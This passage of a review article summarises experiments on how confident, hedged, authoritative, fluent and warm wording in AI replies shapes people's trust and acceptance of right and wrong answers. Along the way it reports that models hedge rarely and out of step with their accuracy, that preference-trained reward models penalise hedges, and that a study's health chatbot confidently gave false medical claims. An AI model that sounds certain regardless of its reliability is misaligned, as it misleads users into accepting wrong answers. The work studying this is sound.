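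Lim and colleagues also report more false alarms with the structured formats. The highest rate was 20.8%, for reasoning divided into smaller questions, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. Those rates amount to about five people and two people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

All three experiments asked participants to look for errors. Someone who reads a chatbot's reasoning to get an answer has no such instruction and probably notices fewer.

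### Confident wording in the reasoning

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral version "likely", and the confident version "definitely" and "obvious". Tone and type of error varied independently, and each participant saw only one version.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
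| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People were less likely to report an error when the wording was confident, a statistically significant effect. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The drop in error reports was greatest for omissions, which were already the hardest errors to notice.

Part of the effect may be that confident wording made people less willing to report any error, real or not. Park and colleagues say they averaged the tone results over the three kinds of error, but that average should be near 58%, well above the figures in the table. The figures fit only if they also included the intact reasoning in the average, where any reported error is a false alarm.

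Confident wording made people less likely to question the reasoning, which matters most when the reasoning is wrong. This effect did not show up in trust, which scored 2.70 for both the neutral and confident versions, or in agreement. An unchanged trust score therefore can't show that a style of explanation is harmless.

The experiment may have missed an effect of tone on trust. Participants rated trust just after deciding whether the reasoning contained an error, which may have made them more critical of every version. The margins of error are also wide enough to allow a difference of about a quarter of a point in trust between neutral and confident wording.

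In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed a short "thinking" statement for five seconds before replying. When the chatbot promised expert, evidence-based guidance in this statement, people described it as trustworthy and competent, although its instructions for giving advice were the same in every condition. The study measured only people's impressions, so it doesn't show whether anyone examined the advice less carefully or was more likely to follow it.

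In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence changed both trust and decisions. They gave 68 people answers to factual questions, each with sound or flawed reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence about the model's confidence in it. People accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed certainty, 91% when there was no such sentence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. Trust in the information was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75 out of 5, respectively.

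Study design may explain why these results differ from Park and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues put the model's confidence in a separate sentence, and each participant saw all three versions, which made the differences easy to notice. Park and colleagues changed words throughout the reasoning, and each participant saw only one version.

Sun and colleagues also found that people accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 94% of those with sound reasoning. People who accepted the flawed versions were not necessarily relying too heavily on the AI, because in the study's published example the answer is right in both versions. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still concludes that the city is not on the West Coast. Someone who knew where Miami is could reasonably accept the answer and ignore the reasoning.

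## Expressions of certainty and doubt

Stating how certain an answer is can change whether people accept it, even when the reasoning stays the same. Unlike most of the explanations discussed so far, such statements could help people identify which answers to doubt. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowers the stated certainty of a claim. Hedges and assurances, like a classifier's confidence scores, are informative if they are calibrated. Psychologists studied how listeners respond to confident people long before chatbots existed.

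### Confident people

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, reported that two thirds of participants would rather have hired that advisor.

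The students also thought that more confident advisors knew more and, in the third experiment, that they had made more correct forecasts. Price and Stone call this use of confidence as a sign of knowledge and accuracy the confidence heuristic. It is sensible if people usually have good grounds for being sure, but it also leads people to trust advisors who sound sure without good grounds.

Listeners can stop trusting confidence when they catch a confident speaker in a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) tested this with court testimony in two experiments, both described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007). In one, 48 students read a transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to some uncertainty. The students found the confident witness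 more credible, except in the half of the transcripts where the witness wrongly placed a thief's departure an hour and a half too early. In those, they found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they believed the uncertain witness more. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two further experiments with opposing witnesses and concluded that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only when they have no better evidence. Once people can see how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they judge the speaker by that.

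The students who compared the financial advisors still preferred the overconfident one, probably because overconfidence in a long series of percentages is much harder to notice than one plain mistake. Noticing overconfidence is often even harder for chatbot users, because they may never find out whether an answer was right.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who think more carefully are less impressed by confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisors more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was fairly certain. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident advisor.

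### Certain, plain and hedged wording from a machine

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how an AI's wording affects whether people rely on it when they have little other information. Twenty-five people played a quiz about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI called Marvin. For each question, they saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that expressed certainty and only about 10% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain replies, such as "The answer is", so they apparently took replies without a hedge to be certain.

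In three further versions, each with 25 new people, participants saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking up the answer instead. When Marvin sounded certain only about right answers and doubtful only about wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time.

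In another version, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 questions, and people relied on those answers 73% of the time. They made the right choice in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable by then. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers early on, people made the right choice less often at first (66%) but recovered completely in the later rounds (98%). False certainty may have left a stronger impression because people lost points when they relied on it, whereas when they looked up an answer Marvin already had right, they only missed a chance to gain a point. The groups were small, though, and the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants.

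How much people rely on a phrase can also depend on which AI uses it. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *REL-A.I.* (2024), fifty people played with two AIs and again saw only the opening words of replies. Both AIs used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other doubtful. People relied on the moderate phrases about half the time, but about five percentage points less often when they came from the AI that usually sounded certain, probably because "I'm pretty sure" sounds like a hedge next to "I'm certain".

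Reliance also varied by subject. In another experiment with 50 people, participants relied on moderately confident wording 58.5% of the time for mathematics questions and 49.6% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. A developer therefore can't assign each phrase a fixed probability and expect people to interpret it the same way in every subject.

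Expressing doubt also has a drawback for the system's maker. People rated the AI that usually sounded doubtful as less competent than the other AI (2.45 versus 3.35 out of 5), and fewer wanted to work with it again (40% versus 74%).

### What ordinary replies convey

If people take plain wording as certain, a model that rarely hedges will seem sure of nearly everything. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues also tested nine language models from 2023, including GPT-4, on multiple-choice questions. Without special instructions, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers. When instructions encouraged them to express one or the other, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Of the answers given with certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of the hedged answers, so the hedges were somewhat informative.

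Training on people's preferences probably explains part of this. In this training, a reward model learns to predict which replies people prefer, and its scores guide the language model. When Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model on replies with different wording, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, replies that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the texts people rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. The difference is small, but it pushes models towards plain statements.

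In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in them. They estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. People read the answers with the model's explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's default explanations, people overestimated how often it was right, and their judgments distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

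Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's confidence, with phrases expressing doubt where confidence was low. This narrowed both gaps. The model therefore had useful information about its own errors that was missing from its default replies. These experiments measured people's beliefs about the answers, so they don't show how much hedges change decisions when people can also look at evidence.

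### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked, and most also saw replies from a fictional search engine. The researchers took these replies from Microsoft's Copilot with few changes, and four of the eight were right.

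The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One had no AI, and another saw the AI's replies without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the replies, chosen at random, opened with a hedge. One saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The links and the rest of the text were identical.

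| | No AI | AI, no hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to rely on the AI in future (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with unhedged replies, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI, confidence in its answers and willingness to rely on it, and significantly raised participants' accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered the first three measures but did not raise accuracy, and none of their effects was significant. People with no AI were significantly more accurate than those who saw unhedged replies. (Their 58.4% agreement is how often they happened to choose the AI's answer.) They also took less time per question, 1.6 minutes compared with 2.1,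 and used their own internet searches for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the unhedged group.

The experiment shows how little people noticed the AI's errors. When the AI was right, accuracy was 88.5% with unhedged replies and 77.9% without AI. When it was wrong, accuracy was 33.0% with unhedged replies and 64.7% without AI. By Berger and colleagues' method, people who would otherwise have disagreed with the AI accepted its answer about 48% of the time when it was right and 49% when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong half the time, the experiment does not show that search engines with AI generally make people less accurate.

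Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their evidence is mixed. The two kinds of hedge differed significantly in people's willingness to rely on the AI in future, but not in agreement or accuracy. Compared with unhedged replies within the same group, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

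An exploratory analysis separates right and wrong replies. The last two columns of the table and the acceptance rates for wrong replies are calculated from the results of that analysis.

| Replies | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, unhedged replies | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
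| First-person group, hedged replies | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged replies | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged replies | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less willing to accept a reply but hardly better, or even worse, at telling right replies from wrong ones. This is to be expected, because the researchers had placed the hedges at random. Even when a reply had no hedge, the first-person group accepted fewer wrong replies than the group that saw no hedges at all. Seeing the AI express doubt on some questions may have made people more careful on all of them, though the researchers did not test this.

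Participants' comments suggest one reason the first-person and impersonal hedges might differ. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question, and someone who thinks a question has no clear answer may see little point in looking further.

### Why it matters which answers carry the hedge

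A hedge does good when it makes people reject a wrong answer and harm when it makes them reject a right one. Let *q* be the share of hedged answers that are wrong. Let *w* be how far a hedge lowers acceptance of wrong answers, and *r* how far it lowers acceptance of right ones. If rejecting a wrong answer means getting the question right, as with yes-or-no questions, the change in accuracy on hedged answers is

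gain = q × w − (1 − q) × r

and a hedge improves accuracy only if

q > r / (r + w)

In the medical experiment, the first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong replies by 8.4 points and of right replies by 3.0 points, so it would improve accuracy if more than about 26% of the hedged replies were wrong. The impersonal hedge lowered acceptance by 15.2 and 11.7 points, which puts its threshold at about 43%. Half of the hedged replies were wrong, so both hedges improved accuracy slightly, even though they did not indicate which replies were more likely to be wrong.

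The same random hedges would make people less accurate if the AI were more accurate. If it were right 90% of the time, only 10% of the hedged answers would be wrong. Assuming people responded in the same way, their accuracy on those answers would fall by about 2 points with first-person hedges and 9 points with impersonal ones. As models become more accurate, hedges need to be concentrated more on wrong answers to be useful.

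Even when an AI expresses doubt in exactly the right cases, this helps little if the person has no better answer. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment on predicting incomes, people accepted the AI's advice more often when it showed high confidence, but they did not make better decisions. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) explain in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that the participants also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

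### Hedges on exactly the wrong answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested well-aimed hedges directly. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, had to pick it out from 24 similar pieces and put it in place. The person could not see the AI's board, and the AI often just repeated the person's vague description. In the recordings they used, the AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

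The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 new people, who took the role of the person giving instructions. After each move, participants chose to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. One group saw the AI's original messages, another also saw the board, and a third saw messages with an added description of the piece the AI had picked. The other two groups saw this description along with hedges on some moves. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones. In the other, a hedge appeared whenever the model's own estimates showed enough uncertainty.

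The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Message and description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
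| Original message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description alone helped considerably because people could compare it with the instruction. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, and people then judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board.

The two kinds of hedge made people about equally cautious, with nearly identical criteria, but only the well-aimed hedges made them better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong moves fell significantly, from 59% with the description alone to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not significant.

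Hedges based on the model's uncertainty fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. The share on wrong moves, 69%, was hardly better than the 64% expected from hedging at random. The hedges lowered acceptance of the wrong moves from 57% to 41% and of the right ones from 87% to 49%. For those drops, the formula gives a threshold of about 70%, so the benefit and harm almost exactly cancelled out. People also accepted more of the unhedged wrong moves (62%, compared with 56% with the description alone), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as reassurance.

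Poelitz and colleagues write that hedges based on the model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. However, these hedges did not significantly worsen people's ability to tell right moves from wrong ones compared with the description alone, and each group had only about 42 people. The comparison with perfectly aimed hedges is firmer, since people did significantly worse with the model's hedges. Participants were also judging recordings, so their choices had no consequences, and people might interrupt less often in a real game.

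In the medical experiment, the group that saw first-person hedges was about nine points more accurate than the group that saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues say that the hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true within each group, where accuracy was only one or two points higher with hedged replies than with unhedged ones.

### Whether models know when to hedge

A model can't hedge appropriately without some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Poelitz and colleagues looked for such a sign by asking GPT-4.1 to estimate the probability that each of the 24 pieces was the intended one. Across all 554 moves examined, these estimates were fairly well calibrated on average: mean confidence was 55%, and the model was right 53% of the time. By contrast, the probabilities the model assigned to its choices as it wrote them averaged 97%.

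Average calibration is not enough to decide which answers to hedge. A weather forecaster who says "50%" every day may be perfectly calibrated in a place where it rains on half of all days, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to take an umbrella. The model also needs to be less confident when it is wrong. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right move has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. For GPT-4.1 it was 65% over all the moves, but only 50% for the moves in the experiment with people.

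The model's uncertainty rose when an instruction was vague, but hardly rose when the board contained several pieces that looked alike. The model often settled on one of the similar pieces and was about as confident in it as in the right one. Newer models had the same weakness. Poelitz and colleagues tested a rule for hedging whenever the spread of a model's estimates was above its median. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the rule would have hedged on 57–68% of wrong moves, but also on 41–48% of right ones.

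In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason at length. They compared the decisiveness of the wording in reasoning traces with several estimates of the model's internal confidence. They found that the two often did not match and that training a model to reason did not bring them closer together. Instructions that had improved the match in other models mostly failed to do so in reasoning models.

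Their figures also show how little a model's wording can change when it gets more answers wrong. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 63% of competition mathematics problems correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a much harder set of expert questions, it answered only 6% correctly, but its decisiveness was still 0.68. Estimates of its internal confidence on those questions were about as high, at 0.65 to 0.73. If a model's internal confidence stays high on questions it can't answer, wording that matches that confidence will not warn users. Larger models' confidence may track their accuracy more closely.

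### General warnings

Many chatbots display a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes". Unlike a hedge on one answer, the notice applies equally to right and wrong answers, so people can't use it to decide which to doubt. It can make people more careful in general, and it may help them recognise the kinds of question a chatbot is likely to get wrong.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that created Marvin, tested whether more detailed warnings would work better than the standard notice. In the preregistered experiment, 116 of the 500 participants formed a baseline group that saw only the standard notice. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with a sample conversation and a reason the reply might be inappropriate. Some read about general risks and others about health risks.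 About half of them also read how language models work and why that creates these risks. All participants then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot and answered questions about trust.

| Measure (1–5) | Standard notice | Detailed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use AI | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The detailed warnings significantly lowered trust (p < 0.001), and the warnings about health lowered it more than the general ones (p = 0.021). Explaining how the models work made no significant difference. The researchers had expected the warnings to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health information, but confidence was slightly lower, though not significantly (p = 0.23).

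The warnings could have improved people's decisions even though confidence did not change. Someone who has just learned that chatbots fail in unfamiliar ways might reasonably feel less sure about when to use one and still choose better. A person can also feel confident and choose badly. Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject particular advice, so the lower trust could reflect better judgment or a general suspicion that would also make people ignore good advice.

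Exploratory results suggest that the warnings' effects varied by task and by person. Compared with the standard notice, the warnings significantly reduced people's preference for chatbots over a web search for medical questions and for advice on living with a health condition. They made no clear difference to preferences for lifestyle advice or emotional companionship, where people favored chatbots with or without the warnings. People who knew more about AI felt more confident in their decisions if they had read the warnings, while those who disliked effortful thinking felt less confident. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 tests of this kind, though, so a few of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

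## Authoritative, fluent and friendly styles

Hedges and warnings give people some information about how reliable an answer is, but a chatbot's general manner usually doesn't, because the same program can give good or bad advice in the voice of an expert, a textbook or a friend. If a style makes people trust the advice more, they are likely to accept more of both the right and the wrong advice.

### How the styles differ

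An authoritative style presents the speaker as an expert whom others should follow. Certainty applies to a particular claim, so a specialist can speak with authority and still call a diagnosis doubtful. Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, and warmth is how much friendliness and concern it expresses. The invented examples below give the same advice in each style.

| Manner | Advice |
|---|---|
| Plain | See a doctor if your cough lasts more than three weeks. |
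| Certain | You definitely need to see a doctor if your cough lasts more than three weeks. |
| Authoritative | As lung specialists, we instruct patients to see a doctor if a cough lasts more than three weeks. |
| Authoritative but uncertain | As lung specialists, we think patients should probably see a doctor if a cough lasts more than three weeks. |
| Curt | Cough over three weeks: see doctor. |
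| Fluent | If your cough has gone on for more than three weeks, the sensible next step is to see a doctor. |
| Warm | I'm sorry to hear about your cough, and it's great that you asked! Please see a doctor if it lasts more than three weeks. |

These styles usually overlap in real speech. In 1982 William O'Barr, who studied courtroom transcripts, described a "powerless" way of speaking that was more common among people of low social status. It typically includes hedges and hesitations, so a speaker who drops them sounds both more certain and more powerful.

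Researchers who study chatbots often use one label for both authority and certainty. For example, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) lists the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues among studies of "authoritativeness", although that experiment varied only whether a reply opened with a hedge. Some effects attributed to authority may therefore be effects of certainty.

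### Authoritative style against a disclaimer

Metzger and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test, an online experiment with 594 people. They varied whether participants first read a disclaimer that the chatbot might give false information, and whether the chatbot spoke in an authoritative style. According to a summary by Degachi and colleagues, people trusted the authoritative chatbot more, and the disclaimer did not change their trust.

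Metzger and colleagues also measured persuasion by asking about people's attitudes to the subject of the conversation. People who trusted the chatbot more had more positive attitudes afterwards. This link is weaker evidence than the effect of style on trust, because the researchers assigned styles at random but could not assign trust. Someone who already liked the subject might have trusted a chatbot that spoke well of it, so the link alone doesn't show that the authoritative style persuaded anyone.

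The null result for the disclaimer resembles one in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an experiment on disclaimers attached to paragraphs of advice. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and the perceived likelihood that the information was correct averaged 4.04. The researchers concluded that people found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. An average over all conditions can't show that, because it could be just as high if one disclaimer had lowered trust and another had raised it. Participants thought the disclaimers had influenced them moderately (3.25 out of 5), and their ratings of this influence varied much more than their ratings of trust.

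Warnings can lower trust, as the detailed ones that Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested did, but chatbots normally display far less.

Degachi and colleagues suggest that developers could use an assertive style to match users' trust to a system's ability. This would work only if the style changed with the reliability of each answer, as hedging does when it is reserved for less reliable answers. A chatbot that always sounded authoritative would also increase users' trust in its wrong answers.

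### Assertive advice for clinicians

In 2023, Francisco Maria Calisto and colleagues had 52 clinicians diagnose breast images with the help of an AI agent that could either assert its findings or merely suggest them. Calisto reported in *Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* that clinicians worked faster and more accurately with this agent than with a conventional one, and that they trusted it more. Novices' accuracy improved the most.

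The researchers recommend matching the agent's tone to the clinician's experience. Simbo AI, a company that sells AI to medical practices, gives figures from Calisto's research that would support this. Interns and junior clinicians made 39.2% fewer errors with a more confident agent, and those with more experience made 5.5% fewer with a more suggestive one. Both groups also worked nearly 1.4 times as fast. These figures are second-hand and may come from a later experiment than the one with 52 clinicians.

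Neither account isolates the effect of tone. The agent adapted both its assertiveness and its explanations to the clinician's experience, so better explanations could have produced the gains. The assertive tone may also have reduced errors without improving clinicians' judgment of the advice, by making novices more likely to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. Testing this would require data on what novices did when the AI was wrong.

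### A chatbot that asks for money

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's authority in an experiment where people had to make a decision. They built "Alex", a GPT-4o chatbot that acted as a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity, and had 360 people chat with it for three minutes. Each person then received an imaginary €10 and chose how much of it to give.

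Alex had eight versions, each combining one style from each of three pairs: authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and rational or emotional. The researchers instructed the authoritative versions to make statements, ask no questions, and use "we" instead of "I". They instructed the submissive versions to sound apologetic and hesitant, ask many questions, and use "I" often. They expected the authoritative versions to collect more money and earn more trust.

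| Outcome | Authoritative compared with submissive | Pessimistic compared with optimistic | Rational compared with emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | no significant effect | slightly higher (p = 0.05) | no significant effect |
| Trust | no significant effect | −0.22 points | no significant effect |
| Perceived competence | no significant effect | −0.37 points | +0.36 points |
| Perceived benevolence | −0.21 points (p = 0.05) | no significant effect | no significant effect |

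An authoritative style changed neither donations nor trust. Its only apparent effect was that people found the authoritative versions slightly less benevolent, and this was only borderline statistically significant.

One explanation is that many people did not notice the difference. In a separate check, 193 people chatted with one of the versions and said which styles it had. They identified optimism or pessimism correctly 89% of the time but authority or submissiveness only 59% of the time, with "I am not sure" counted as wrong. The figures below combine the rational and emotional versions.

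| Version | People who identified its authority or submissiveness correctly |
|---|---|
| Authoritative and pessimistic | 87% |
| Authoritative and optimistic | 68% |
| Submissive and pessimistic | 62% |
| Submissive and optimistic | 24% |

Genç and colleagues suggest that a cheerful tone sounds confident and so hides submissiveness. Overall, 77% of people recognised the authoritative versions as authoritative. If the unsure answers were spread evenly, about 48% also perceived the submissive versions as authoritative, a difference of only about 29 percentage points. If authority affects only people who perceive it, the experiment would have shown less than a third of that effect. The researchers planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect reduced this much.

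Genç and colleagues also checked the wording by generating 800 replies and counting the words with software that sorts vocabulary into psychological categories. The only significant difference between the authoritative and submissive versions was that the submissive ones used "I", "me" and "my" more often. The two versions did not use words that express certainty at significantly different rates, even though the researchers had told the authoritative versions to avoid words such as "maybe".

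This weakness in the experiment also makes the result more useful here. The experiment came close to varying authority while certainty stayed the same, and trust did not change. It also, in effect, tested first-person pronouns, which made no detectable difference to trust or donations. Pronouns may matter more in a sentence like "I'm not sure", which admits a limitation of the speaker, than in a fundraising message, where "I" mostly replaces an organisation's "we".

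Trust scores can be poor predictors of decisions. The pessimistic versions tended to collect more in donations, even though they scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 lower on perceived competence. Across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more, so the lower scores would predict about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92).

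Genç and colleagues think that the pessimistic versions may have made people feel bad and that people gave money to feel better, but they did not test this. The correlation between trust and donations could also exist because giving increased trust. People rated their trust after deciding how much to give, and someone who has just been generous may want to believe that the fundraiser deserved it.

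A request for a donation also differs from most advice because people don't need a fundraiser's expertise to decide whether to help animals, and the decision has no correct answer. An authoritative tone might matter more for questions about medicine or law, where people look for an expert.

### Fluent and conversational replies

People may take fluent writing as a sign of good information, even when it includes no claim to expertise. For example, they might rate a fluent chatbot that makes things up about as credible as a curt one that is accurate. To test this, an experiment has to vary fluency and accuracy separately.

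That result would be hard to interpret, because the two chatbots would differ in both fluency and accuracy. In simplified form,

difference in credibility = gain from fluency − loss from errors

A difference of about zero could mean that fluency made up for errors people noticed, or that people noticed no errors and did not care about fluency. Testing the other two combinations, a fluent, accurate chatbot and a curt one that makes things up, would distinguish these explanations.

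*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and received a more or less conversational reply. Every reply gave false information, which kept accuracy constant. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

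People who received the more conversational replies found the information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain that people commonly believe machines lack intuition and a human touch, but set that belief aside when a reply is chatty. Sundar also thinks a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question. If so, the effect comes partly from apparent relevance and not only from friendliness or fluency.

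The experiment used only false information, so it can't show whether a chatty style would also make true information more believable. It probably would, since the style doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The account also gives no effect sizes, and participants rated credibility without having to act on the advice.

The experiment also tested ways to make people check the replies. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two other groups had a button that let them check whether evidence supported the reply, which one group could choose to click and the other had to click to continue. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. Nearly half of the participants with the optional button used it.

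Like the disclaimer in Metzger and colleagues' experiment, the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Those who clicked an optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, as may those who opened a source in the experiment with Theta. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. A check also supplies new information about the claim, so it can lower trust in a false reply without making people generally suspicious of chatbots that write in a chatty style.

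### Warmth

Warmth could raise trust in a different way from authority. Psychologists distinguish cognitive trust, based on a belief that an advisor is competent and reliable, from affective trust, based on a feeling that the advisor cares. A friendly chatbot might gain affective trust without seeming any more competent.

In the student thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su (2026) had 227 people read about a woman called Anna who asked a chatbot either how to protect an online account or whether to wear a mask on the bus. The precise version of the account advice was a numbered list of five steps, the first of which was to review the security alert. The supportive version gave the same advice but first acknowledged how Anna might feel.

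Supportive wording increased affective trust, as expected. Precise wording had only limited effects on cognitive trust, although Su had expected it to make the chatbot seem more competent. Cognitive trust was the better predictor of whether people would follow the advice. Affective trust predicted this only in low-risk situations.

The high-risk and low-risk stories differed in Anna's age as well as in risk. She was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk stories and a student in the low-risk ones, so participants may have considered what an older woman should do, and not only the danger.

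Compliments have a similar effect to supportive wording. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of dealing with another social being than a neutral one did (4.10 compared with 3.56). Statistical analysis linked this sense to greater intention to use the chatbot and to more of both kinds of trust, most strongly affective trust. Because this effect is indirect, compliments may not raise trust overall. They could also lower it in another way, for example by seeming insincere.

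Two experiments by the same Dutch researchers tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people's decisions, with differing results. In the first, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong one was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than an individual.

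Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues think warmth sways people when they are unsure. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots. Some people always checked and others never did. Those who consulted another AI were more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search were not.

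In the second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) used a question with no right answer. They told 407 people in Britain about a flood barrier planned for an invented city, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for its risks. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

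The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. A warm version added praise for the participant's question and a few emojis. Another version explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, an approach the researchers call contextualization. A third version combined the two approaches, and a neutral version used neither.

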